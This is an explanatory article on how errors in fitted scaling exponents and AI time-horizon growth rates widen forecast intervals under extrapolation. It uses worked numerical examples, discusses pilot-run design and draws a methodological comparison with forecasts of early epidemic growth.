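# How uncertainty in fitted scaling exponents grows when AI capabilities are extrapolated

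## What is being extrapolated, and what an interval around it means

Extrapolating AI capabilities means fitting a simple formula to past results and extending it to future training runs or dates. Forecasters mostly use two kinds of formula. One relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it, and the other relates what AI systems can do to the date. Each contains a number that sets how steep the line is. Forecasters estimate that number from limited measurements, so the estimate has some error, which matters much more far from the data than close to them.

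### Loss against compute

Developers train a language model by having it predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They score it by its loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that the training consumes. Loss tends to fall with compute in a regular way, and a formula fitted to that regularity is a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues studied such laws systematically for language models in 2020, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form, written here with E for the floor:

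L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss floor, which would remain even with unlimited resources. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the excess loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Training runs with the same compute budget can differ in model size or settings, so *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the lowest loss at each compute level before fitting. The fitted curve therefore describes the best runs at each budget, and a typical run will not match it.

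Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms turns the law into log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, a straight line with slope −α. The loss itself curves on the same axes because the floor, E, makes up more of it as compute grows. In the invented example below, the floor is 2 and α is about 0.3, so every tenfold increase in compute halves the excess loss, L − E.

| Relative compute | Excess loss | Loss | Slope of log loss from the row above |
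|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.079 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.25 | −0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 2.125 | −0.025 |

The slope of the log excess loss is −0.30 in every row. Extending a straight line through the first two losses without subtracting the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.74 at a relative compute of 1,000, which is below the floor used to generate the numbers.

The exponent also determines how many more resources a given improvement requires. Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the resources. That is about 1,000 times as much compute with α = 0.10 and about 2,200 times with α = 0.09, so an error of 0.01 in the exponent can change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

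A second form separates the two things that compute buys, a larger model and more training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), following a 2022 proposal by Hoffmann and colleagues, interprets E as the unpredictability of natural text, the N term as the penalty for a model of finite size, and the D term as the penalty for a finite sample of text and for stopping training before it has converged. The formula has five free parameters, and its A and α differ from those in the one-input law.

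The two forms are linked because training compute is roughly 6·N·D. If a developer splits a fixed compute budget between N and D to minimise the loss, the excess loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). When α and β are both 0.3, the exponent for compute is 0.15, so a reader comparing published exponents has to check which resource each one refers to.

All of this holds only over a limited range. With very little data, a model does barely better than a best guess, and near the floor, more data no longer improves it. Zhao and Ren place the power law between these two plateaus and treat an exponent as a description of one model family over its fitted interval. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise calls the law a local empirical model, not a theorem.

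### Capability against time

Loss says little about which jobs a system can do, so a second kind of trend follows capability directly. The best known comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and ran each AI system about eight times on each task. For each system they then fitted the chance of success as a function of how long the task takes a person:

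p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and β, unrelated to the exponent above, sets how sharply success falls off with task length. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h, the system's 50% time horizon, is how long humans take on tasks that the system solves half the time. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

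A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

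Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found a doubling time of 207 days. Their fit has the form h = h₀·2^(g·t), where t is now calendar time in years and g is the number of doublings per year, about 1.8. Plotting log₂ h against t gives a straight line with slope g, so g corresponds to the exponent in a scaling law, with years on the horizontal axis instead of log compute.

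METR's method of measuring horizons does not force that line to be straight. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the statistical model that produces the horizons does not use release dates, so the exponential trend is purely empirical. They also stress that each point on the chart is an estimate. When they let difficulty vary freely with human time, they found it nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on the chart.

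The estimated growth rate depends on where the fit starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to November 2026. Citing that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of about a work week, but notes that most of the human times in the newer suite are estimates.

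### Three kinds of interval

In an invented example, the longest horizon of any AI grew by 1.4, 1.9, 2.1, 1.7 and 2.4 doublings in five successive years. Assume each gain is an independent draw from a normal distribution around one true rate. The average gain is 1.9 doublings a year.

The standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.43 to 2.37 doublings a year, or a doubling time between 154 and 256 days. The 95% means that if someone could rerun the five years many times and calculate an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true rate.

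A credible interval does support that second reading, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution that the forecaster writes down before using the data. The interval is a range that holds a stated share of the probability, given the prior, the model and the data. Suppose a forecaster expected 1.5 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Combining that prior with the five gains (and treating their standard error as known) moves the estimate to 1.73 and gives a 95% credible interval of 1.48 to 1.99. With a nearly flat prior, the credible interval would be almost the same as the confidence interval.

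A prediction interval is a range for a new observation, so it accounts for that observation's own noise as well as the error of the fit. For the sixth year's gain, it runs from 0.74 to 3.06 doublings, which means the horizon could grow by a factor of 1.7 to 8.3. With fifty years of equally scattered data, the confidence interval would shrink to about ±0.11 doublings around the average, but the prediction interval would still be about ±0.77, because more data doesn't reduce the noise in a single year's gain.

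Published figures use more than one of these types of interval. The 207-day doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and METR says intervals like this show how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band around the mean log excess loss, assuming that the floor and the power law are right. Even if both assumptions held, a single new training run would fall outside such a band more than 10% of the time.

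*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval based on judgment. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. This range is a 60% prediction interval, and it will look narrow beside a 95% interval only because its percentage is lower.

### Four sources of error

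The first source of error is noise in the data. Two training runs with the same budget and different random seeds end at slightly different losses, and an estimated time horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. The noise is very large for the longest tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Some of this error is common to every point, which distorts the trend less. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, all the horizons will be too long, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the related effect of errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed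 by less than 10% in every variation. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by about five months, however far away it is, whereas an error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the milestone is.

Noise causes error in the fitted parameters, because a range of slopes can fit a dozen scattered points. Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast interval as the logarithmic distance from the fitted runs grows, and that estimating the floor as well adds more uncertainty. For a straight line, the variance has an exact formula. Most published intervals cover only noise and parameter error.

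Wrong curve shape, or misspecification, means that the formula differs in form from the process that generated the data. The two-input loss law is a standard choice, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists alternatives with three to nine free parameters, along with a family that gains three more for every bend it allows. For time horizons, METR found that an exponential fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also set aside the logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because there was no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. But I think any early data that cannot locate a ceiling also cannot do much to rule out a distant one.

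The last source is a change in the process after the data end. New training methods or different data can move the curve, though *Fast and Simplex* cites studies in which most proposed techniques lowered the offset without changing the exponent. Trends over time are more exposed to such changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. A constant-rate trend fitted to data up to October 2025 has no term for such a change, so even a carefully calculated interval around it leaves the change out. More measurements inside the old range would reduce the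 noise and the parameter error, but not the error from a change in the process.

### The parallel with early epidemics

Epidemiologists met the same statistical problem earlier and have had more chances to check their forecasts. In the first weeks of an outbreak, case counts are few and growing fast, and health ministries want to know how large the epidemic will be months later, far outside the data. Exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, while slower growth bends downward. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* uses a generalized-growth model that can fit either pattern, but over a short stretch the bend can be too slight to see. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* warns that early data may not contain enough information to determine the type of growth, and that models assuming exponential growth can greatly overestimate the final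 size. The epidemic's course also changed after the forecasts were made, and dire early estimates probably helped bring about the international response that made them wrong. The comparison with AI applies only to method, because an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and forecasters have no equivalent limit to show where AI progress would have to slow.

A forecaster starts with a straight line and calculates how the effect of an error in its slope grows with distance, then looks at how epidemic forecasts performed when the trend might have been curved. The next step is to fit the loss law, which means estimating the floor too, and the data may not determine the exponent at all. Bootstrap and Bayesian methods turn that fit into intervals. To forecast capability over time, the forecaster also has to choose a growth curve before combining the errors in compute, capability and date. The resulting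 intervals then have to be checked against results that were not used in the fit.

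## Calculating how an error in the exponent grows with distance

When the loss floor is known, the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and linear regression gives an exact formula for its error at any distance from the data. The formula depends only on the measurement noise and the compute of each pilot run (a small training run made to predict a large one), so a developer can calculate how far a set of pilot runs can be extrapolated before running any of them.

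### The error of a fitted line

Let x be the natural logarithm of compute and y the natural logarithm of excess loss, so the law is y = ln A − αx. We assume n pilot runs with independent errors in y, each with standard deviation σ. Because the logarithms are natural, σ = 0.02 means that the runs scatter by about 2% of their excess loss.

A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, the point (x̄, ȳ). Its prediction at a target x* is therefore the height at that point plus the slope times the distance:

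ŷ(x*) = ȳ − α̂·(x* − x̄)

The height ȳ is an average of n measurements, so its variance is σ²/n. The variance of the slope is σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)² and measures how widely the runs are spread. The two errors are uncorrelated, because ȳ gives every run the same weight and the weights in the slope add up to zero. So the variances add, with the slope's multiplied by the squared distance:

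standard error at x* = σ·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

The 1/n term is constant. The other term is zero at the centre of the data and exceeds 1/n at distances greater than √(Sxx/n), the standard deviation of the runs' positions. Much further out, the standard error is nearly proportional to distance from the centre.

The error grows linearly with distance only on the logarithmic scale. An error of δ in the exponent shifts ŷ by δ·(x* − x̄), which multiplies or divides the predicted excess loss by (C*/C̄)^δ, where C* is the target compute and C̄ is the compute at the centre of the data. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies this error factor by 10^δ.

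A prediction interval for a new run needs an extra 1 under the root, as Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* shows:

standard error for a new run = σ·√(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

To get a 95% interval, the forecaster multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This value is larger than the familiar 1.96 because σ is estimated from the same few runs.

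The band that Zhao and Ren draw from synthetic pilot runs widens in this way between the runs and the forecast point.

### Seven pilot runs

This example uses seven invented pilot runs spaced half a decade apart (a decade is a factor of ten), from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, the unit developers use to measure compute. The fitted exponent is 0.15 and the scatter around the line is σ = 0.02. That exponent is realistic for language models, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* obtained compute exponents of 0.16 and 0.178 from the same published data by two methods.

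The centre is at 10^19.5 FLOP. The squared distances from it add up to 7 square decades, or 37.1 in natural-log units. The standard error of α is therefore 0.02/√37.1, or about 0.0033, which is only about 2% of the exponent.

A target of 10^24 FLOP lies 4.5 decades from the centre, so the sum under the root is 1/7 + 4.5²/7 = 3.04. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 95% of this sum. The standard error of the line is 0.035. With five degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57, which gives a 95% band of about ±9% in excess loss. If σ were known in advance, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the band would be ±7%.

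| Target (FLOP) | Decades from centre | 95% band for the line | 95% interval for one new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19.5 | 0 | ±1.9% | ±5.5% |
| 10^21 | 1.5 | ±3.5% | ±6.2% |
| 10^22 | 2.5 | ±5.2% | ±7.3% |
| 10^24 | 4.5 | ±9.0% | ±10.3% |
| 10^27 | 7.5 | ±14.7% | ±15.6% |

The percentages are differences in natural logarithms, so the upper side is slightly wider than the lower, at +9.4% and −8.6% for 10^24. At the centre, most of the uncertainty about a new run comes from the run's own noise. By 10^24 that noise hardly matters, and the developer would learn little about how wide the forecast should have been by repeating the large run several times.

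The runs also differ in how much they affect the prediction. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) writes the prediction as a weighted sum of the measurements, where run j has weight 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/Sxx. The squares of these weights add up to the expression under the root above. For a forecast at 10^24, the largest of the seven runs has a weight of 1.11, the middle one 0.14 and the smallest −0.82.

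Because the smallest model has a negative weight, overestimating its loss lowers the forecast. Suppose the developer tuned this model badly and its excess loss came out 2% too high. The fitted line would be too steep and the forecast at 10^24 would be 1.6% too low, making the large run look better than it should. This mistake is likely because, as Lourie and colleagues found, small models are the most sensitive to hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate). It is also systematic. If the shortfall in tuning shrinks steadily as models grow, the points can still lie close to a straight line, and the error won't show up in σ.

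### From excess loss to compute

A 9% error in excess loss sounds tolerable. But developers often want to know how much compute it will take to reach a given loss, and that answer is much less certain. Solving the power law for compute gives

ln C = (ln A − ln ε)/α

where ε is the target excess loss. If the line is too high by δ near the target, it reaches the required height later by δ/α. So the error in log compute is roughly the error in log excess loss divided by the exponent. In the example, 0.0896/0.15 = 0.60, and e^0.60 is about 1.8. The compute needed for the loss predicted at 10^24 FLOP could therefore be about 1.8 times higher or lower.

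This is a first-order approximation, because it uses the band's width at 10^24 even for crossings further out, where the band is wider. Finding where the band's edges cross the target loss gives a factor of 1.76 on the low side and 1.88 on the high side.

A shallow line has to run a long way sideways to make up a small difference in height, so small exponents make the problem worse. The same ±9% band gives these ranges:

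| Exponent | Compute uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 |

Predicting when one system will overtake another can be harder still. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted loss laws to two kinds of model that handle images and text, one with a separate component for processing images and one without. The kind without it started behind but improved faster, with an exponent of 0.378 against 0.300, so it should overtake the other at some amount of compute. Calculating that amount involves dividing by the difference between the exponents, which is only 0.078, so an error of 1% in the ratio of the two excess losses changes the result by about 14%.

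The fits used budgets up to 10^21 FLOP. The 80% intervals for the exponents were narrow, at 0.369 to 0.387 for the simpler design and 0.288 to 0.311 for the other. The 80% interval for the crossover ran from 4.2×10^21 to 1.0×10^22 FLOP, a factor of 2.4. The order of the exponents was much more certain than the crossover, since the simpler design had the larger exponent in all 4,000 refits to resampled data.

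### Number, spacing and range of the pilot runs

For n runs spaced evenly at intervals of Δ in log compute, Lourie and colleagues give Sxx = Δ²·n(n² − 1)/12. Doubling the number of runs at the same spacing also doubles the range and cuts the standard error of α by a factor of about 2.8. Doubling the number of runs within the same range cuts it by a factor of only about 1.4.

The table below changes the design of the seven-run example and keeps σ, α and the target of 10^24 FLOP the same.

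| Pilot runs | Total compute (original = 1) | Standard error of α | 95% band in excess loss | Factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 from 10^18 to 10^21 | 1.0 | 0.0033 | ±9.0% | 1.8 |
| 13 from 10^18 to 10^21 | 1.6 | 0.0026 | ±6.0% | 1.5 |
| 7 from 10^19.5 to 10^21 | 1.5 | 0.0066 | ±14.7% | 2.7 |
| 7 from 10^18 to 10^22 | 8.7 | 0.0025 | ±6.1% | 1.5 |
| 7 from 10^17 to 10^21 | 0.9 | 0.0025 | ±7.5% | 1.7 |
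| 4 at 10^18 and 3 at 10^21 | 2.1 | 0.0022 | ±6.5% | 1.5 |

Placing all seven runs in the top half of the range takes more compute and gives a worse forecast, as bad as using the original runs to predict 10^27. Extending the range upward by a factor of ten helps about as much as adding six runs inside it, but takes more than five times the compute. Part of the benefit of using thirteen runs instead of seven comes from the t multiplier, which falls from 2.57 to 2.20.

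The benefit of extending the range downward depends on the power law still holding at 10^17 FLOP and on the developer finding good settings for very small models. Finding those settings takes many extra runs, which the cost column leaves out, so the extension takes more compute than that column shows. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 hyperparameter configurations at each model size, they could not recover a usable law. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 configurations, and accurate only with 256.

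Putting all the runs at the two ends of the compute range gives the smallest error in the exponent, but two levels of compute can't show whether the line bends. In one comparison, Lourie and colleagues compromised by fitting the law at two well-separated model sizes and keeping a third, larger one to check it.

They also worked out how to split a fixed compute budget when the main error comes from incomplete tuning. Their example has four model sizes, each run takes four times as much compute as one at the size below, and the target is one step beyond the largest. The forecast weights the results at each size, from smallest to largest, by −½, 0, ½ and 1. The best plan is to make most of the runs at the smallest size but use most of the compute on a few runs at the largest. The second-smallest size has zero weight, so it doesn't affect this forecast, although it would affect one at another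 distance.

In the formula, adding another run of the same quality never makes the forecast worse. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), which selects pilot runs based on the target scale, warns that fitting every available run may not give the best forecast when the target is much larger. This suggests a cause that the formula leaves out, such as small runs following a different curve from large ones.

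### When the floor is unknown

The calculations so far assume that the floor is known, but it rarely is. An error in the floor changes the excess loss by the largest fraction at the largest runs, where the excess loss is smallest. If the excess loss is 0.1, a floor that is wrong by 0.01 changes it by 10%, five times the noise in the example. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* likewise objects that subtracting a floor and fitting a line requires an extremely accurate floor, which you can usually get only by fitting the whole curve first.

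Fitting the whole curve adds a third parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the errors in such a fit. The rule uses a matrix J with a row for each run and a column for each parameter. Each entry is how much the prediction for that run changes when that parameter changes. The uncertainty comes from inverting JᵀJ. When one column of J is nearly a combination of the others, the data can hardly separate the parameters, and their intervals become very wide.

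The effect of moving the floor, relative to the excess loss, grows as C^α. Across the seven pilot runs it rises from 0.60 to 1.68 times its value at the centre, and a straight line accounts for almost 98% of the variation. Raising the floor therefore looks almost exactly like making the line steeper, and the two can be distinguished only by the slight bend that makes up the remaining 2%.

If the noise is still 2% of the excess loss, the standard error of α rises by a factor of 6.8, from 0.0033 to 0.022. A 95% interval for the exponent would run from about 0.09 to 0.21. The estimates of the floor and the exponent have a correlation of 0.99, so a fit that overestimates the floor will almost always overestimate the exponent too.

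Within the range of the data, the two errors cancel and both fits look good, but their predictions diverge further out. Suppose the excess loss at the centre of the pilot runs is 1 and the law predicts 0.21 at 10^24. With a known floor, the 95% band for the loss there is ±0.02. With a fitted floor, it is about ±0.17, or 80% of the predicted excess loss. The straight-line approximation behind the calculation is less reliable for an interval that wide, so the exact figure means little. Even so, an ordinary-looking set of pilot runs clearly provides little information about a run a thousand times larger than any of them.

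Real fits show the same exchange between floor and exponent:

- *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted six models from the public Pythia series and found that leaving out the floor cut the exponent almost in half.
- In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, which had six points per system over about one decade of compute, lowering the assumed floor to 5% of its fitted value reduced one exponent from 0.300 to 0.144.
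- Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic example in which two nearly equally good fits, extended to 300 times the training range, disagree 74.6-fold about the compute needed.

The choice of floor can even change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a language model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. When each design had its own fitted floor, the one that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger scales, but it never did when the two shared a floor. Sharing a floor is reasonable if both models learn from the same data and could in principle predict it equally well, but six or seven small runs can't test that assumption.

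### Changing an exponent on its own

Published exponents often have only two decimal places, and this rounding can substantially change predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of the Chinchilla model gave its data exponent as 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found the value 0.2849 in the 2022 paper's source file. At 10^11 training tokens, rounding the exponent down by 0.0049 multiplies the data term by (10^11)^0.0049, or about 1.13, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. The study typically used about 10^11 tokens, so the error appears even without extrapolation.

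An exponent error of 0.0033 in the seven-run example changed the forecast by only 3.5%, even 4.5 decades away. The rounding caused a larger error because it changed the exponent without adjusting the coefficient B. In the term B/D^β, B is the height of the line at a single token, so changing β alone rotates the line around a point eleven decades from the data. A new fit with the exponent held at 0.28 would have given a smaller B, and the line would have rotated around the middle of the measurements.

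The same mistake is easy to make with error bars. In the seven-run example, the coefficient A is the height of the line at 1 FLOP, 19.5 decades below the centre of the data, and its standard error is about 15%. Combining that with the error in α as though the two were independent gives a standard error of 23% at 10^24 FLOP. The correct figure is 3.5%, because the two errors almost cancel, which separate error bars can't show. Measuring compute relative to the centre avoids the problem, because the height and the slope are then uncorrelated.

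An exponent predicted from theory also has an error. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent as γ/(2β), using two measured properties of a text collection. γ describes how quickly the next word becomes more predictable with more context, and β describes how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the measured γ was 0.265 ± 0.016. This 6% error gives the predicted exponent a 6% error as well, before counting any error in β.

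### The same calculation for dates

Suppose an AI time horizon doubles every 3.7 to 5.1 months. Starting from an agreed level today, the two ends of that range give:

| Years ahead | Growth at 3.7 months | Growth at 5.1 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5-fold | 5.1-fold | 1.9 |
| 2 | 90-fold | 26-fold | 3.4 |
| 3 | 850-fold | 130-fold | 6.4 |
| 5 | 76,000-fold | 3,500-fold | 22 |

The doubling times differ by less than 40%, but after three years the forecasts differ by more than a factor of six. The two rates are 0.89 doublings a year apart, so the ratio between the forecasts grows by a factor of 1.85 each year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the three-year range is about 340-fold. The arithmetic mean of the two ends, 850 and 130, is 490, which is too high.

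Forecasting a date requires dividing by the growth rate, just as forecasting compute requires dividing by α. A 100-fold increase takes 6.6 doublings, which is 25 months at the faster rate and 34 at the slower. Dividing by the growth rate amplifies errors much less because the trend is steep. A factor-of-two error in the time horizon moves a milestone by only one doubling time, but the same error in the excess loss, with an exponent of 0.15, changes the compute required by a factor of 100.

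## Estimating early growth: what epidemic forecasting found

The error formula for a fitted line is correct only if the true trend is straight. Epidemiologists forecasting a new outbreak can rarely assume this, because cases that seem to double at a steady pace may already be slowing. So they often add a parameter for the shape of the curve and estimate it together with the growth rate.

### A growth rate and a shape

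The generalized-growth model has two parameters, r and p:

dC/dt = r·C^p

Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, applied an equation from demography to outbreaks: dC/dt = rC^p. C is the cumulative number of cases at time t, so dC/dt is the number of new cases per unit time. The parameter r sets the speed of growth, and the growth-shape parameter p sets how new cases depend on the total so far. When p = 1, new cases are proportional to the total, so growth is exponential. When p = 0.5, new cases rise linearly over time, and when p = 0, the same number of people fall ill every day.

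For p below 1, the equation has an exact solution, with C₀ as the number of cases at the start:

C(t) = (r(1 − p)t + C₀^(1−p))^(1/(1−p))

Total cases eventually grow as time raised to the power 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p = 0.5 and 25 when p = 0.96. Over a few weeks, growth with a power of 25 looks very much like exponential growth.

The solution also implies that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is 2.8% longer when p = 0.96 and 32% longer when p = 0.6. Doubling times lengthened in this way in the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, estimated that the first doubling took 1.04 weeks and the eighth took 3.68 weeks (95% interval 2.59 to 7.12). Their version of the model also limited the epidemic's final size, so the later doublings slowed partly because the epidemic was approaching that limit.

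### Simulating and refitting

Viboud and colleagues put intervals around r and p with a bootstrap, and Chowell and colleagues extend it to forecasts:

1. Fit r and p to the new cases in each day or week by least squares, usually with C₀ fixed at the first observation.
2. Simulate a dataset by drawing each day's count from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the fitted curve on that day. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean.
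3. Refit r and p to the simulated dataset.
4. Repeat the last two steps a few hundred times. Viboud and colleagues used 200 simulated datasets and Chowell and colleagues used 300.
5. Extend every refitted curve to the forecast date and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Each projected curve uses an r and a p from the same refit, so the method keeps the correlation between the two, which separate error bars leave out. The spread of the curves reflects only parameter error. To get a prediction interval for the count on a given day, the forecaster also has to sample random noise around each curve.

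Chowell and colleagues advise testing the procedure on simulated data with known parameters before using it on a real outbreak. In their test, the estimates agreed with the true values and the 95% intervals contained 95% of the points.

### Treating near-exponential growth as exponential

*Is it growing exponentially fast?* tested how much error results from fitting an exponential to growth that is slightly slower than exponential. Its simulated outbreaks started from one case, with r = 0.4 per day and p between 0.90 and 0.96. A disease generation, the time from one infection to the infections it causes, lasted 5 days. For each setting, the study generated 500 outbreaks with Poisson noise and fitted both models to the first 3 to 5 generations.

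The exponential fits gave biased estimates of r, and the bias grew as the data increased from 3 generations to 5. The generalized-growth estimates centred on the true value and became more precise with more data.

The exact solution shows why more data made things worse. With p = 0.96, consider an exponential that starts at one case and passes through the true total on the last day of data. Its rate is 0.359 per day if the data end on day 15, 0.347 if they end on day 20 and 0.336 if they end on day 25, moving steadily further from the true r of 0.4. Part of this bias comes from the definition of r, which equals the growth rate only when there is a single case. The rate of 0.336 is a fair average over the 25 days, but the actual growth rate has fallen to 0.286 by day 25, so a forecast that extends the exponential starts with a rate that is already too high.

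The study then fitted the exponential to three generations of data and forecast the next three. Even at p = 0.96, the forecasts quickly diverged from the simulated outbreaks. In a noise-free version, the true total is about 216.5 (1.24^25) on day 15 and about 18,050 (1.48^25) on day 30. An exponential that matches day 15 reaches about 46,900 (216.5 squared) on day 30, which is 2.6 times too high. The outbreak doubles 7.8 times in the first 15 days but only 6.4 times in the next 15, when the exponential would double another 7.8 times.

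| p | Cases on day 15 | Cases on day 30 | Matched exponential on day 30 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 217 | 18,050 | 46,900 | 2.6 times |
| 0.93 | 150 | 6,070 | 22,400 | 3.7 times |
| 0.90 | 110 | 2,660 | 12,100 | 4.6 times |

A forecaster on day 15 could not have ruled out exponential growth. Applying the matrix rule for curve fits to this outbreak, with Poisson noise, gives a standard error for p of about 0.033 at best, so 0.96 is only a little over one standard error from 1. With ten more days of data, the standard error falls to about 0.004 and the difference from 1 is clear. It falls so much because the outbreak has grown. New cases rise from about 70 a day on day 15 to nearly 1,300 on day 25, which reduces Poisson noise from 12% of the count to less than 3%.

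### The shape of real outbreaks

Viboud and colleagues fitted the model to the early phase of 20 outbreaks. The average estimate of p was 0.61, and most estimates were between about 0.4 and 0.98. The estimates for two district-level Ebola outbreaks were lower, at 0.14 and 0.21.

| Outbreak | Data points | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 days | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 |
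| Smallpox, Khulna, 1972 | 9 weeks | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 9 weeks | 0.86 | 0.68–1.0 |
| Ebola, Gueckedou, 2014 | 11 weeks | 0.71 | 0.31–1.0 |
| Ebola, Montserrado, 2014 | 10 weeks | 0.60 | 0.46–0.77 |
| HIV/AIDS, Japan, from 1985 | 11 years | 0.50 | 0.47–0.54 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 11 days | 0.42 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Ebola, Bomi, 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.14 | 0–0.37 |

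Eleven weeks of data from Gueckedou, the district in Guinea where the West African Ebola epidemic probably began, could not show whether new cases were growing exponentially or more slowly than a straight line. Seven of the 20 intervals reach 1.0, which represents exponential growth, and they stop there because the study did not allow for faster growth.

Viboud and colleagues suggest that growth is slower than exponential when people mostly infect a small circle of contacts, or when they change their behaviour as the disease spreads. They also cite an earlier finding that the West African epidemic looked exponential as a whole, although it consisted of district outbreaks that started at different times and each grew more slowly than exponentially. A smooth aggregate trend can therefore have a different shape from the processes that produce it.

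Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, tested the model on an epidemic that infected 2,026 farms. They fitted the model to the first 10 days of notifications, then the first 15, and so on up to 45, and forecast the next 10 days each time. With 10 to 15 days of data, the interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1.0. With 20 to 30 days, p was about 0.6 and the interval was well below 1. The model's 10-day forecasts followed the rise of the epidemic, while exponential forecasts became progressively worse.

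I would not attribute all of the narrowing to the additional data. The authorities closed livestock markets on day 16 and banned animal movements nationwide a day later. Shanafelt and colleagues think such measures probably helped slow the epidemic, so the later data may reflect a different process. The forecast horizon was also short, at ten days, and the test took place years after the epidemic ended.

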